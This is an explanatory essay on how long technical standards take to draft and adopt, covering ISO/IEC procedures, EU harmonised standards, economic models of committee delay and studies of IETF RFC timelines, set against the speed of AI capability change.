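# How long technical standards take to mature compared with AI capability cycles

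## What a technical standard is and how its age is measured

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, test or describe something, precisely enough that people working separately can follow it and get compatible results. There are standards for the size of a sheet of paper, the radio signals between a laptop and a wireless router, and the tests a lift must pass. Standards are voluntary unless a customer, contract or law requires them, but most companies follow them anyway because incompatible products are hard to sell.

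Committees write most technical standards, usually over several years. That delay hardly matters for paper sizes, but it may matter a great deal for artificial intelligence, because AI systems change markedly within months and lawmakers, especially in the European Union, have left much of the detail of their AI rules to standards that committees are still writing. Judging how serious the mismatch is requires measuring both speeds, and the figure for standards depends heavily on which events mark the start and end of the process.

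### Who writes standards

The oldest route to an international standard is through formal bodies organized by country. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers almost every subject, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic ones, are both federations of national standards bodies. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* lists nearly 21,000 ISO standards and 2,556 working groups, the small teams of experts who draft the standards. Europe's own formal bodies are CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. Under an agreement with ISO, CEN can adopt an international standard whole.

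The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open engineering body that writes the protocols computers use to exchange data over the internet. People take part as individuals, mostly by email. Regular participants give it about nine hours a week, by the World Bank's account, and the organisation runs on about $7 million a year. The internet pioneer David Clark summed up its culture in a remark that ten Oever and Moriarty reproduce in a guide for newcomers: "We believe in rough consensus and running code." Rough consensus means broad agreement without unanimity, and running code means that a specification should rest on software that already works. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) produces the Wi-Fi standards. Engineers vote as individuals in its wireless working group, but under more formal procedures than the IETF's.

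Industry consortia are groups of companies that write specifications under their own rules. EMVCo, which the payment card networks own, maintains the specifications for chip cards. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, writes a specification for recording where a picture or video came from. A consortium needs agreement only among its members, which can save time, and it can take the finished document to a formal body afterwards.

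The World Bank gives some support for ranking the three by speed. It notes that ISO needs consensus twice, first among experts and then across countries, which can make it slower but also more representative and its standards more durable. But this argument is based on how ISO is structured, and open bodies have difficulties too. The IETF's process document lists several reasons why practice is messier than the simple process it sets out, including the difficulty of writing a good specification and the need to consider everyone the specification affects.

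A standard's legal status also depends on the type of body that publishes it. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standardisation in the EU, only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, count as international standardisation bodies. The IETF specifications that the internet runs on are therefore not "international standards" in EU law.

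### From proposal to publication

*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the joint rulebook of ISO and IEC, sets out the usual sequence of steps. Other bodies name the steps differently and skip or merge some, but the general sequence is similar.

| Stage | What happens | Time under the ISO/IEC rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee explores an idea | ISO and IEC cancel it after 24 months without a proposal |
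| Proposal | Member countries vote on whether to start | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment and experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final draft, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
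| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | Within 6 weeks |

A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the voting members and a commitment from at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, to provide experts. The enquiry and approval votes pass only if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Between votes the committee works by consensus, which the rules define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. A single objecting country has no veto, but it has a right to be heard, and the committee must answer every comment it receives.

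The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Committees can also issue lesser documents. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent need and requires only a simple majority in one eight-week ballot. It can be a document that an outside organisation, such as a consortium, has already published. It lasts six years at most, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

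Even so, the default voting and comment periods on the full route add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing and revising the standard.

### The official time limits

ISO used to let project leaders choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single limit would replace these options on 5 October 2026. Under the new rule, ISO automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months of entering the committee's work programme, or the approval stage within 36 months. An International Standard can have one extension of up to 12 months.

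A standard can take longer than three or four years without missing a deadline, because the time limit starts only after the proposal has passed and ends before the final vote. A project that used all the time the ISO/IEC rules allow would spend 24 months as a preliminary item, 12 weeks in a proposal ballot and 48 months reaching the approval stage. The central office would then take up to 24 weeks to circulate the final draft, hold the vote and publish. The standard would appear about six years and eight months after the committee first took up the idea. The limit also excludes time that laboratories spend comparing test results.

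A long-time member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security, writing in IsecT's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), expects tighter time limits to leave some new standards less polished, because experts will run out of time to settle every comment. The same writer worries that a country that dislikes a project could kill it by stalling, and names AI security among the fields where rapid change makes global agreement especially hard. This is one insider's opinion, which the writer calls "somewhat cynical", and the rule is too new to check against results.

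Under the new rules, each published standard carries a stability date, the year until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, that date is at most five years after publication. The committee must then confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, and a confirmation can last up to 12 years. Committees may start a revision sooner if they see a need, but a revision is a new project that goes back through the drafting and voting stages. Committees can't use the quick correction procedure to replace information that is merely out of date.

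### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a committee writes a standard for some new kind of sensor. All the dates here are invented.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | Formal start: the body registers the project |
| January 2011 | First draft: outsiders can read a text |
| January 2013 | First products: companies sell sensors built to a draft |
| January 2014 | Publication: the body issues the finished standard |
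| January 2015 | Legal recognition: a public authority gives the standard effect under a law |
| January 2018 | Use by half the market |

The time a standard takes depends on which events start and end the count. For the sensor standard, a defender of the committee can cite the two years from the first draft to the first products, while a critic can cite the eight years from the formal start to use by half the market. Counting from publication instead of the formal start reduces those eight years to four, although the sensor's history is the same.

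Comparisons therefore need fixed terms. *Drafting time* runs from the first public draft, or from the formal start if there was no public draft, to publication. *Adoption time* runs from publication to use by a stated share of the market, normally half. *Standardisation latency* is the sum of the two. The sensor standard has a drafting time of three years, an adoption time of four and a latency of seven. For a standard that supports a law, latency ends at legal recognition instead of adoption, because the standard can support the law only once it is recognised. Measured to legal recognition, the sensor standard took four years.

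These definitions don't fit every case exactly. Companies sometimes ship products based on a draft, so some adoption can happen before the measured adoption period begins. The IETF has two grades of finished standard, Proposed Standard and the higher Internet Standard, and measuring to the higher grade gives a longer time. Salz and Bradner (2026) keep both grades in their draft revision of the IETF's rules. ISO's working and committee drafts circulate inside the committee, so for ISO projects it is usually better to measure from the formal start.

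The choice of starting point also makes a large difference in real projects. In November 2023, ISO registered a project to revise ISO 7372, a directory of data elements for international trade, on a 24-month timetable. By February 2024, the project leader thought that was too short. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records the committee's decision to extend the timetable to 36 months, with the enquiry ballot due in September 2025 and publication in November 2026. The planned time to publication was three years from registration but only a little over 13 months from the enquiry ballot.

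Official figures can mislead in the same way. ISO's earlier timetable for project leaders put publication in month 36 of the longest track, whereas the new 36-month limit runs only to the approval stage. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that when the European Commission proposed a new standardisation law in October 2026, it estimated that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Six years is twice ISO's limit, but the reported estimate has no stated start or end point, so it doesn't show how much slower the European system is.

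### How a law can rest on a standard

To avoid amending a law every time a technique changes, parliaments usually state a goal in the law and leave the technical detail to a standard. For example, a law might require that lift doors not injure passengers. The standard would set the maximum force with which a door may close, and specify where on the door to measure it and with what instrument.

Some laws require companies to follow a named standard, which makes a voluntary document compulsory. The EU mostly prefers a softer arrangement, which begins with a *standardisation request*, in which the Commission formally asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write standards in support of a particular law. A European standard written in response is a *harmonised standard*. Once the standards body has published it, the Commission assesses whether the standard meets the legal requirements it aims to cover.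 If it does, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* requires the Commission to publish a reference to it "without delay" in the EU's Official Journal.

That reference gives the standard its legal effect. From then on, a product that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities must presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. A company may ignore the standard and meet the legal requirements another way, but it must then show that its product complies. Until the reference appears, every company has to show this itself, even if the finished standard is already on sale.

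Adopting an existing standard doesn't always remove the wait. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system required of companies under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard.

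Complaints that this system is slow long predate the current AI models, and they come from inside the EU institutions as well as from industry. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that delays in standard-setting are among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software, lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, "particularly software", among the system's problems. This applies to AI, which changes faster than most software.

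A *capability cycle* is the time AI systems take to change by a stated amount, such as one model release or one doubling in the length of task they can complete. Its length depends on the amount chosen, just as latency depends on the milestones chosen.

If a standard takes years to write and the technology changes in months, a rule that depends on the standard may regulate very little in the meantime, because companies have a goal to meet but no agreed test of whether they have met it. Once the standard is published, the rule may regulate the systems that existed when the committee settled the text, several capability cycles earlier. How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. A duty to keep logs may stay useful through many model releases, while a test designed around the weaknesses of one generation of models may not work for the next.

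## Why committees take long: economic models of delay

A standard usually takes years, and voting and comment periods account for only part of that time. Economists have tried to explain much of the rest by conflicts of interest. Companies on a committee may all want a common standard, but each prefers its own design, and a consensus rule lets each hold out for it.

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, make wireless sensors that can't exchange data with each other. Each company earns 1 if the designs stay incompatible. Under a common standard each earns 2, and the company whose design becomes the standard earns 1 more. Both prefer either standard to none, but each prefers its own. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses payoffs of this kind to describe standard-setting in general. The winner's extra gain can come from patents it can license, a head start in production,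 or existing customers whose equipment would be costly to change. If the extra gain is close to zero, the companies may agree in one meeting.

The winner could pay the loser to agree, but standards bodies discourage this. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains that such payments between competitors might break competition law, and that companies might submit weak proposals just to collect the money.

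### Committees and markets compared

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling such a dispute. In the market, the companies don't negotiate. Either can commit irrevocably to its own design, and if one commits first, the other follows. If both commit at the same moment, they end up incompatible. In the committee, neither company commits until one accepts the other's design. Economists call this a war of attrition, a game in which each player waits for the other to give up and waiting hurts both. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, according to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*.

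In a simplified version, Alder and Birch earn nothing until they agree, and each year of waiting reduces the value of an agreement by about 10%. Birch can concede now and get 2. Waiting a year would reduce that by about 0.2, which is worthwhile only if Alder is at least 20% likely to concede in the meantime and give Birch an extra 1. Alder faces the same calculation. In equilibrium, each concedes at a rate of 20% a year, which leaves both indifferent between conceding and waiting, and the average wait is two and a half years. If the winner's extra gain rises from 1 to 2, a 10% chance is enough to justify waiting, and the average wait doubles to five years.

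Farrell and Saloner found that, in their model, committees are slower than markets but more likely to produce a common standard. Committees also do better overall, even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which companies negotiate but can also go ahead alone, does better still.

The market may be slower than the model implies, because customers who fear choosing the losing design can put off buying. Dranove and Gandal, cited in Farrell and Simcoe's survey, found that the early announcement of a rival disc format, DIVX, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD.

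Still, the committee is far from ideal. In the example above, each company's expected payoff from the war of attrition is 2, the same as it would get by conceding on the first day. If the companies tossed a coin on the first day instead, each would get 2.5 on average.

### Deadlock as a test of quality

A coin toss is as likely to pick the worse design as the better one. In Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 model, each company knows the quality of its own design but not its rival's, and the two companies can't compromise. If the committee adopts a design of quality *q*, the winner gets *W* × *q* and the loser gets *L* × *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*.

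A company with a good design has more reason to hold out, because winning would pay it more, while its payoff from conceding depends only on the rival's design. The company with the weaker design therefore concedes first, and the committee ends up with the better one. The price is delay. A company whose design has quality *q* concedes at time

*t*(*q*) = (*v* / *r*) × ln(μ / *K*(*q*)), where *v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*.

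Here *r* is the yearly discount rate, μ is the average quality of designs, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average from designs of quality *q* or better. The variable *v*, which Farrell and Simcoe call the vested interest, is the winner's extra gain as a fraction of the loser's payoff, and doubling it doubles the wait.

Suppose excellent designs are rare, so that the chance of a design's quality exceeding *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* ≥ 1. The average quality is then 2, and the formula reduces to (*v* / *r*) × ln *q*. Alder's design has quality 2 and Birch's has 1.5, *L* is fixed at 2, and the discount rate is 10%. The last two columns average over all possible pairs of designs and reduce the chosen design's quality to account for the wait.

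| Winner's share *W* | Vested interest *v* | Years until Birch concedes | Average value of holding out | Average value of an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 1.78 | 2.00 |

Alder's design wins in every row, so a larger prize lengthens the wait without changing the outcome. Choosing the better design is worth the average delay when the prize is smallest, but when it is largest, the companies would do better on average to choose by coin toss on the first day.

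Farrell and Simcoe then ask when a neutral party, who can't judge the designs, should break the deadlock by choosing one at random. With the distribution used in the table, the neutral party should never step in if *v* is below 1, and should do so immediately if *v* is above 1. With many other distributions, it should let the companies hold out for a while before choosing. For instance, if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is again 10%, it should choose after about 17 months when *v* is 0.5 and after about 12 months when *v* is 1.5. The neutral party should step in sooner when the companies stand to gain more from winning.

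A company with a poor design has reason to concede rather than wait for the coin toss. If its rival has held out this long, the rival's design is probably much better, and the loser's share of a good standard can be worth more than the winner's share of a bad one.

The neutral party could be a government that sets a deadline, a large customer, or a committee member with no stake in either design. Giving a neutral member the deciding vote may be more practical than an openly random decision, which might put companies off adopting the standard. Committees can also reduce the vested interest, for example by limiting what patent holders may charge. That need not discourage companies from improving their designs, because a shorter delay also lets them profit from a good design sooner.

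Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, adds two remedies for delay, changing the voting rules and starting early. Starting early lets a committee agree before companies have invested in rival designs, but Farrell and Simcoe note in their survey that companies have little reason to contribute technology while they see no commercial use for it.

Time limits can change when members give way. Damiano, Li and Suen (2012), in *Optimal Delay in Committees*, modelled a committee whose members don't pool what they know because their preferences differ. Limited delays between rounds of decision-making can help such a committee reach the right decision. Under the best sequence of delays, members make no concessions for a period before the deadline, then concede fully at the end. A committee that seems stuck shortly before its deadline may therefore be close to agreement.

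This argument depends on quality being the reason some companies wait longer than others. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other factors could matter too. Small companies are often keener than large ones to have any standard, so a large company's design may win simply because the company is willing to wait longer.

### Waiting for a better proposal

In a war of attrition the designs never improve, and neither side can offer the other anything. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, dropped both assumptions. Each committee member in his model sponsors one proposal, and every round has the same steps:

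1. Each member pays a cost to take part and produces a new version of its proposal, of random quality. If the old version was better, the member keeps that.
2. The member with the best proposal puts it forward as the standard and can add concessions, such as a technical compromise or cheaper patent licences.
3. The other members vote. If even one refuses, the committee goes on to another round.

Two parameters determine how well this works. Omega (ω) measures the private gain from winning. When it is zero, everyone benefits equally from a standard, whoever proposed it. Gamma (γ) measures how effective concessions are. A concession that reduces the winner's payoff by 1 raises the recipient's by γ, so concessions are as good as cash when γ is 1 and useless when it is 0.

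Members accept a proposal if it gives them at least as much as they expect from carrying on. The committee therefore adopts the first proposal whose quality reaches a cut-off, *q*\*, and a higher cut-off means a longer wait.

Some of that wait is efficient. Another round is worthwhile as long as the likely improvement in quality outweighs the cost of taking part and the loss from having the standard later. If winning brings no private gain (ω = 0), all members agree on when to stop. If concessions are as good as cash (γ = 1), the winner can fully compensate the others, and the committee again stops at the right point. Delay is excessive only when ω is above 0 and γ is below 1. The losing members then hold out past the efficient point, hoping to have the best proposal next time, and the winner won't concede enough to make them stop.

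A simplified version with Alder and Birch shows the effect. Each round produces one proposal, equally likely to come from either company, with a quality anywhere between 0 and 1. A rejected proposal is lost, and each round of waiting reduces the value of any agreement by 10%. Taking part costs nothing. When a proposal is adopted, both companies receive a benefit equal to its quality, but the company that didn't propose it pays the other a fixed royalty. Neither company can offer concessions.

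| Royalty | Cut-off quality | Average number of rounds | Average quality of the standard | Expected payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 4.7 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The first row is efficient. As the royalty rises, the standard gets better, but both companies are worse off on average because the improvement doesn't make up for the wait. If the winner could waive the royalty, the outcome would return to the one in the first row.

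A larger private gain doesn't always lengthen the wait, because when a market is more valuable, all members can also lose more from delay, which encourages them to settle. Simcoe shows that a larger private gain won't shorten the wait if it doesn't increase the total gain from a standard, as with a royalty that only moves money between members, or if members are patient enough. The prediction that more effective concessions never lengthen the wait needs neither condition.

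The models differ on how committee size affects delay. In Simcoe's model, a member of a large committee has little chance of winning the next round and so gains little from holding out, which brings the delay closer to the efficient level. By contrast, Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a result by Bulow and Klemperer in which a large group can take a very long time to agree if a member who concedes gains nothing until the others concede too, as when a standard needs near-unanimous support. Simcoe notes that large committees often consist of a few coalitions of similar strength, so the number of coalitions may matter more than the number of members.

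### Why adoption takes time after publication

Users may be slow to adopt a published standard even if nobody disputes its content. Many standards have network effects, meaning each user benefits more when others use compatible products. A company that switches early may have nobody to exchange data with, so it has a reason to let others go first. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that early adopters bear most of the burden of this temporary incompatibility, which can keep an old standard in use for too long. Farrell and Klemperer recount that the paper compared such users to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator.

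Farrell and Klemperer also describe a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which a small uncertainty about timing is enough to stop a switch that everyone wants. Suppose two companies each earn 4 a year while both use the old standard and would each earn 5 if both used the new one. A company left alone on the old standard earns 2, and one alone on the new standard earns nothing. Each can choose a target date for switching but can't be sure of hitting it exactly. Switching before the other company costs 4 a year, because the early company earns nothing instead of 4, while switching after it costs only 3, because the late company earns 2 instead of 5. Each company therefore aims to switch slightly later than the other, and neither ever switches.

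Incompatible designs can delay adoption for a long time. Inventors had a fax system by 1843, but according to Rohlfs, whom Farrell and Klemperer cite, incompatible systems held fax back until companies agreed on a standard in the late 1970s. In the 1990s, two equally good but incompatible designs for 56k modems, which connected computers over telephone lines, slowed sales until the International Telecommunication Union issued a third. A large user can sometimes end the waiting by switching first, because its move makes switching more worthwhile for everyone else. Products that also work with older equipment largely avoid the problem.

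Slow adoption can be justified, because switching can strand people who still depend on the old standard. Farrell and Saloner found that users may also switch too quickly. For a standard that supports a law, latency includes any delay in the committee but not the time users wait before adopting the standard.

### What the models predict and leave out

Together, the models predict that consensus will usually take longer when more money depends on the outcome, a pattern that Simcoe found in the IETF's records. They also predict that some of the delay will lead to better standards, but this is less certain. Simcoe warns that a longer argument may do little for quality if each concession makes the design clumsier. The models also include only the committee members' gains. People who will use the standard may lose from a delay, or benefit from having more time to prepare.

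Much delay has nothing to do with strategy. The models leave out volunteers who fit drafting around their jobs, lawyers who check the text against a law, and translators. Simcoe mentions slow chairs, complex technology and queues for review, which can delay a document that nobody opposes. A round in his model also has no fixed length in weeks, so the theory can show what makes a wait longer but not how many years a standard should take.

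Two further assumptions fit AI rules poorly. In both the war of attrition and Simcoe's model, every member prefers any of the proposed standards to none. A company that expects a safety standard to raise its costs may prefer to have no standard at all, so it loses nothing by stalling. Simcoe's model also assumes that members can keep their best draft from round to round without loss of quality. A draft test for AI systems can become less useful while the committee argues about it, in which case waiting improves the standard less than his model implies.

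## How long standards documents take: studies of committee records

Researchers need records of real projects to measure how long committees wait, although economic models can explain why they do. The IETF's records are unusually good for this because it keeps dated drafts online, along with the emails in which engineers argue about them.

The IETF publishes its finished documents as Requests for Comments, or RFCs. An RFC begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post. If a working group adopts the draft, its members revise it until they reach rough consensus. The rest of the IETF then has a last chance to comment, a steering group reviews the text, and editors prepare it for publication. Many RFCs give background information or describe experiments rather than set standards, but they go through much the same process.

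### The slowdown since 1998

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) used the IETF's administrative database to study 5,707 RFCs from 2001 to 2020. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days (about 15 months) in 2001 to 1,170 days (about 38 months) in 2020.

Huitema (2021), *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, is a much smaller study. Huitema picked 20 RFCs at random from 2018, reconstructed the history of each and asked authors what had delayed the documents. Huitema then compared them with random samples of 20 RFCs from 1998 and 20 from 2008.

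| Year of publication | Median days from first draft | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 365 | Huitema (18 RFCs with known dates) |
| 2001 | 469 | McQuistin and colleagues |
| 2008 | 1,081 | Huitema (20 RFCs) |
| 2018 | 1,221 | Huitema (20 RFCs) |
| 2020 | 1,170 | McQuistin and colleagues |

The slowest of the 1998 documents took 699 days, and 15 of the 20 from 2018 took longer than that. Most of the slowdown seems to have happened before 2008. Samples of 20 are too small to tell whether the process slowed further from 2008 to 2018.

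The increase in the time RFCs take is harder to explain. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs had not become longer. RFCs did cite more earlier documents, and the number of requirements per page rose until about 2010, but neither change was strongly correlated with the time taken. The number of revisions was strongly correlated with it, which suggests that RFC authors spent much of the extra time changing the text.

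More people may also be joining the discussion. The share of RFC authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 people in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter by 2015. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that this could explain the delays, though difficult documents might both attract more correspondents and take longer.

### Where the time goes

Seventeen of Huitema's 2018 documents came through the IETF's own process, and the other three came through a separate route for independent authors. The 17 took three years and four months on average, including about two years and nine months in the working group stage. (The study's abstract gives two years and ten months for that stage, but the average in its detailed results is 999 days.) Review by the wider IETF and preparation for publication took three to four months each.

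Only eight of the 20 documents were standards. They took an average of about three years and eight months, after correcting one total that the table repeats from a neighbouring row. The quickest took 327 days and the slowest 1,871, or just over five years.

A document's page count is a poor guide to how long it will take. Two of the standards were eight pages long. One, which lets web browsers keep a live connection open over a newer version of the web's main protocol, took 327 days. The other, an extension to an encryption protocol, took 1,228 days. Its authors had to look for a working group that would take it, and eventually had to help set up a new one. By the time the standard came out, some of the companies that might have used it had lost interest.

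Other delays had equally ordinary causes:

- The slowest standard changed the format of messages between routers. Its developers tried to make old and new formats work side by side in the same network, which proved too complicated.
- A document telling people to stop using two weak encryption methods spent 280 days between the IETF's call for comments and approval, mostly because nobody was pushing a discussion about how to label an older document.
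- A method for controlling congestion on the internet had been in use for years before anyone drafted an RFC about it. The authors gave the job low priority, and at one point only one of them was working on it.

At least one of the 20 documents in the sample, on rerouting traffic when part of a network fails, took a long time because people disagreed strongly. But many of the delays came from complexity, busy volunteers or lack of interest, which the economic models leave out. Even the authors' final check, which the IETF calls AUTH48 because it should take 48 hours, took 39 days on average.

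Whether the extra time improves documents is disputed. *The Making of an RFC in today's IETF* (Huston, 2020) describes a draft Huston co-wrote that was still waiting for publication after 29 months and 22 revisions. Huston thought it still contained errors, and that the IETF could have published something of similar quality within a month or two. Readers had also reported about one error for every three RFCs, but that figure doesn't show how many errors the reviews had caught.

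Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino found in *Learning When to Quit* (2018) that US patents more often cite RFCs that went through more revisions before publication, although each further revision adds fewer citations. This could mean that revision improves a document, or that people put more work into important ones.

### How much of the delay comes from commercial conflict

To test whether companies cause delay by holding out for their own designs, Simcoe used the IETF's non-standards to separate the effect of such conflict from other causes of delay. Non-standards go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but nobody has to change a product to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

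The sample was 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once. The average time from the first working-group draft to the last revision was 774 days for standards, 595 for non-standards and 487 for drafts that expired without publication. These figures leave out earlier drafts by individuals and the final editing. Measured in roughly the same way, Huitema's 2018 sample would average about 780 days instead of nearly 1,200. Comparing Simcoe's 774 days directly with the 1,170 days for 2020 would therefore exaggerate the slowdown.

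Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list that were companies, judging by their email addresses. The paper calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. An invented example shows how the comparison works:

| Company share of the mailing list | Days for a standard | Days for a non-standard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 500 |
| 90% | 850 | 516 |
| Difference | 250 | 16 |

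Standards and non-standards both take longer in the more commercial group. The 16 extra days for non-standards can't come from conflict over designs, so they must have another cause, such as more complex technology. That cause presumably delays standards by 16 days too, which leaves 234 of their 250 extra days to attribute to conflict. Dividing 234 days by 30 percentage points gives 7.8 days per point.

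Simcoe's main estimate was also 7.8 days per percentage point of company share. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard. Other versions of the comparison gave 5.4 to 12.3 days per point, or about five to twelve months in total. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products, and close to zero in some other areas.

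The method assumes that non-standards are free of conflict, which isn't always true. Authors who meet fierce opposition can publish a document as information instead of as a standard. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before its authors did this. Such cases add conflict to the comparison group, which would normally make the estimate too low. The 12.3-day figure comes from a version that tries to correct for them, but it is also the least precise.

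All these day counts come from a June 2010 draft. The abstract of the final article, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, gives no day counts, but Simcoe still links the slowdown to conflicts that commercialisation created.

Conflict can't be the whole explanation, though. The time taken rose by 49 days a year for standards, but also by 31 days a year for non-standards. The estimated effect of commercialisation, 234 days, is only about half of the 490-day increase for standards over ten years.

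Commercial conflict explains even less of the next rise in the median, which was about 600 days between 2001 and 2008. Companies already made up more than 80% of participants by 2001, so their share could grow by at most 20 points. At 7.8 days per point, that would add at most 156 days. Commercial conflict could explain more only if each point came to cause much more delay, and Simcoe did find that the effect was growing.

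### Why one estimate is twice as long

Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, puts the time to produce an RFC at six to eight years, about four times as long as 20 years earlier. That is roughly double what the other two studies found. The slides don't explain the method, and both charts of the time from draft to RFC are labeled "Missing data", so why his estimate is higher can only be inferred.

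The figure may be a mean, but averaging alone is unlikely to double it. A few very slow documents can pull a mean far above the median, but in Huitema's 2018 sample the mean was slightly below the median, and only one document in 20 took more than six years.

The starting point could matter more. Drafts often change names when they move from an individual author to a working group. In an appendix to the final version of their study, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2024) trace an RFC on home networks through three names, with one version under the first, two under the second and 18 under the third. Counting from the third name would miss the first three versions. The other two studies start from the first draft in the IETF's records, but those records don't always go back to the origin of an idea. The document on weak encryption methods, for example, took 548 days according to Huitema, but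 it replaced a similar draft that had stalled in another working group. Tracing every idea back to its earliest version would give longer times.

The dates make it hard to believe that the process slowed sharply after 2020. A typical RFC from 2020 began in about 2017. If a typical RFC from 2023 had taken six years, it would also have begun in about 2017, so the IETF would have spent three years publishing mostly documents from the same period. Huston's own counts don't suggest a sudden slowdown either. The average age of open drafts rose by only 11 weeks, from two years and 17 days in August 2020 to 825 days in February 2024.

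A quarter of six to eight years is one and a half to two years, which fits the other studies' figures for the early 2000s. The studies therefore disagree about recent years, and missing or mismatched records seem the most likely explanation.

For a typical recent document, a little over three years is a better estimate than six to eight, which is closer to a worst case. Someone who needs to be fairly sure of having the document in time would need to allow more time, because a quarter of the 2018 sample took longer than four years and two months.

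### How many drafts succeed

Huston also estimates that about one draft in five becomes an RFC. This figure is easier to check because the slides show the calculation, which divides 8,225 RFCs since June 1989 by 39,719 drafts to get 21%.

Ganglmair and colleagues used a more careful method and reached a similar figure. Of the 16,091 projects that began between 1996 and 2009, 24% led to an RFC. They linked drafts that had changed names so that each project counted once. Otherwise, the home networks document would count as three drafts with a success rate of one in three, even though it was a single project that succeeded.

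Success rates varied widely between kinds of draft. Among projects that started in a working group, 56% succeeded. Many of the others made little progress, and almost 40% of proposals were never revised. Once a proposal reached its fifth version, its chance of being abandoned at any given version was below 10%. The one-in-five figure therefore describes the prospects of a newly posted draft and is much too pessimistic for one that a working group has been revising for a year.

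### Unfinished and abandoned projects

Any study of durations has to decide how to treat unfinished projects, whose final duration is unknown. Statisticians call this problem *censoring*. Leaving these projects out makes the process look faster than it is, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished.

Suppose a committee starts five projects in January 2020, and a researcher looks at the records in January 2024.

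| Project | What eventually happens | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Published after 2 years | Published after 2 years |
| B | Published after 3 years | Published after 3 years |
| C | Published after 5 years | Unfinished after 4 years |
| D | Published after 8 years | Unfinished after 4 years |
| E | Abandoned after 3 years | Abandoned after 3 years |

The two published standards took an average of two and a half years. The average for all four projects that eventually succeed is four and a half years. Counting C and D, which were still unfinished, as if they had finished on the day of the study gives an average of three and a quarter years, which is still too low. The researcher can safely say only that two of the five projects produced a standard within four years.

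Project E creates a different problem, *survivorship*. Because it produced no standard, a study of only published standards will miss it. Even in 2030, when the average of four and a half years is correct for the standards that exist, that average leaves out the one project in five that produced nothing. A lawmaker who needs a particular standard has to consider both how long it will take and whether it will ever appear.

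Simcoe's data contain an example of censoring. The average time to become a standard appears to fall from 1,002 days for drafts that began in 2001 to 703 days for those that began in 2003. But 27 of the 2003 drafts were still unfinished when the data ended in June 2008. If all 27 had become standards that day, after about five years each, the 2003 average would have been about 900 days. At least part of the apparent improvement comes from leaving out the unfinished drafts.

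Ganglmair and colleagues excluded recent projects from their main results. Their records ended in September 2015, when 3,526 projects were still active, nearly all of them from 2010 or later. Dropping only the active projects would have been misleading, because the remaining recent projects were those that had succeeded or failed quickly. The researchers therefore also dropped 4,161 finished projects that had begun in 2010 or later.

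The average age of open drafts is not a reliable measure of completion time. In the example above, the two projects still open in January 2024 are both four years old, but they will take five and eight years to finish. The average can also overstate completion time, because very slow drafts stay in the count for years. One draft in Huston's list had been open for more than 22 years.

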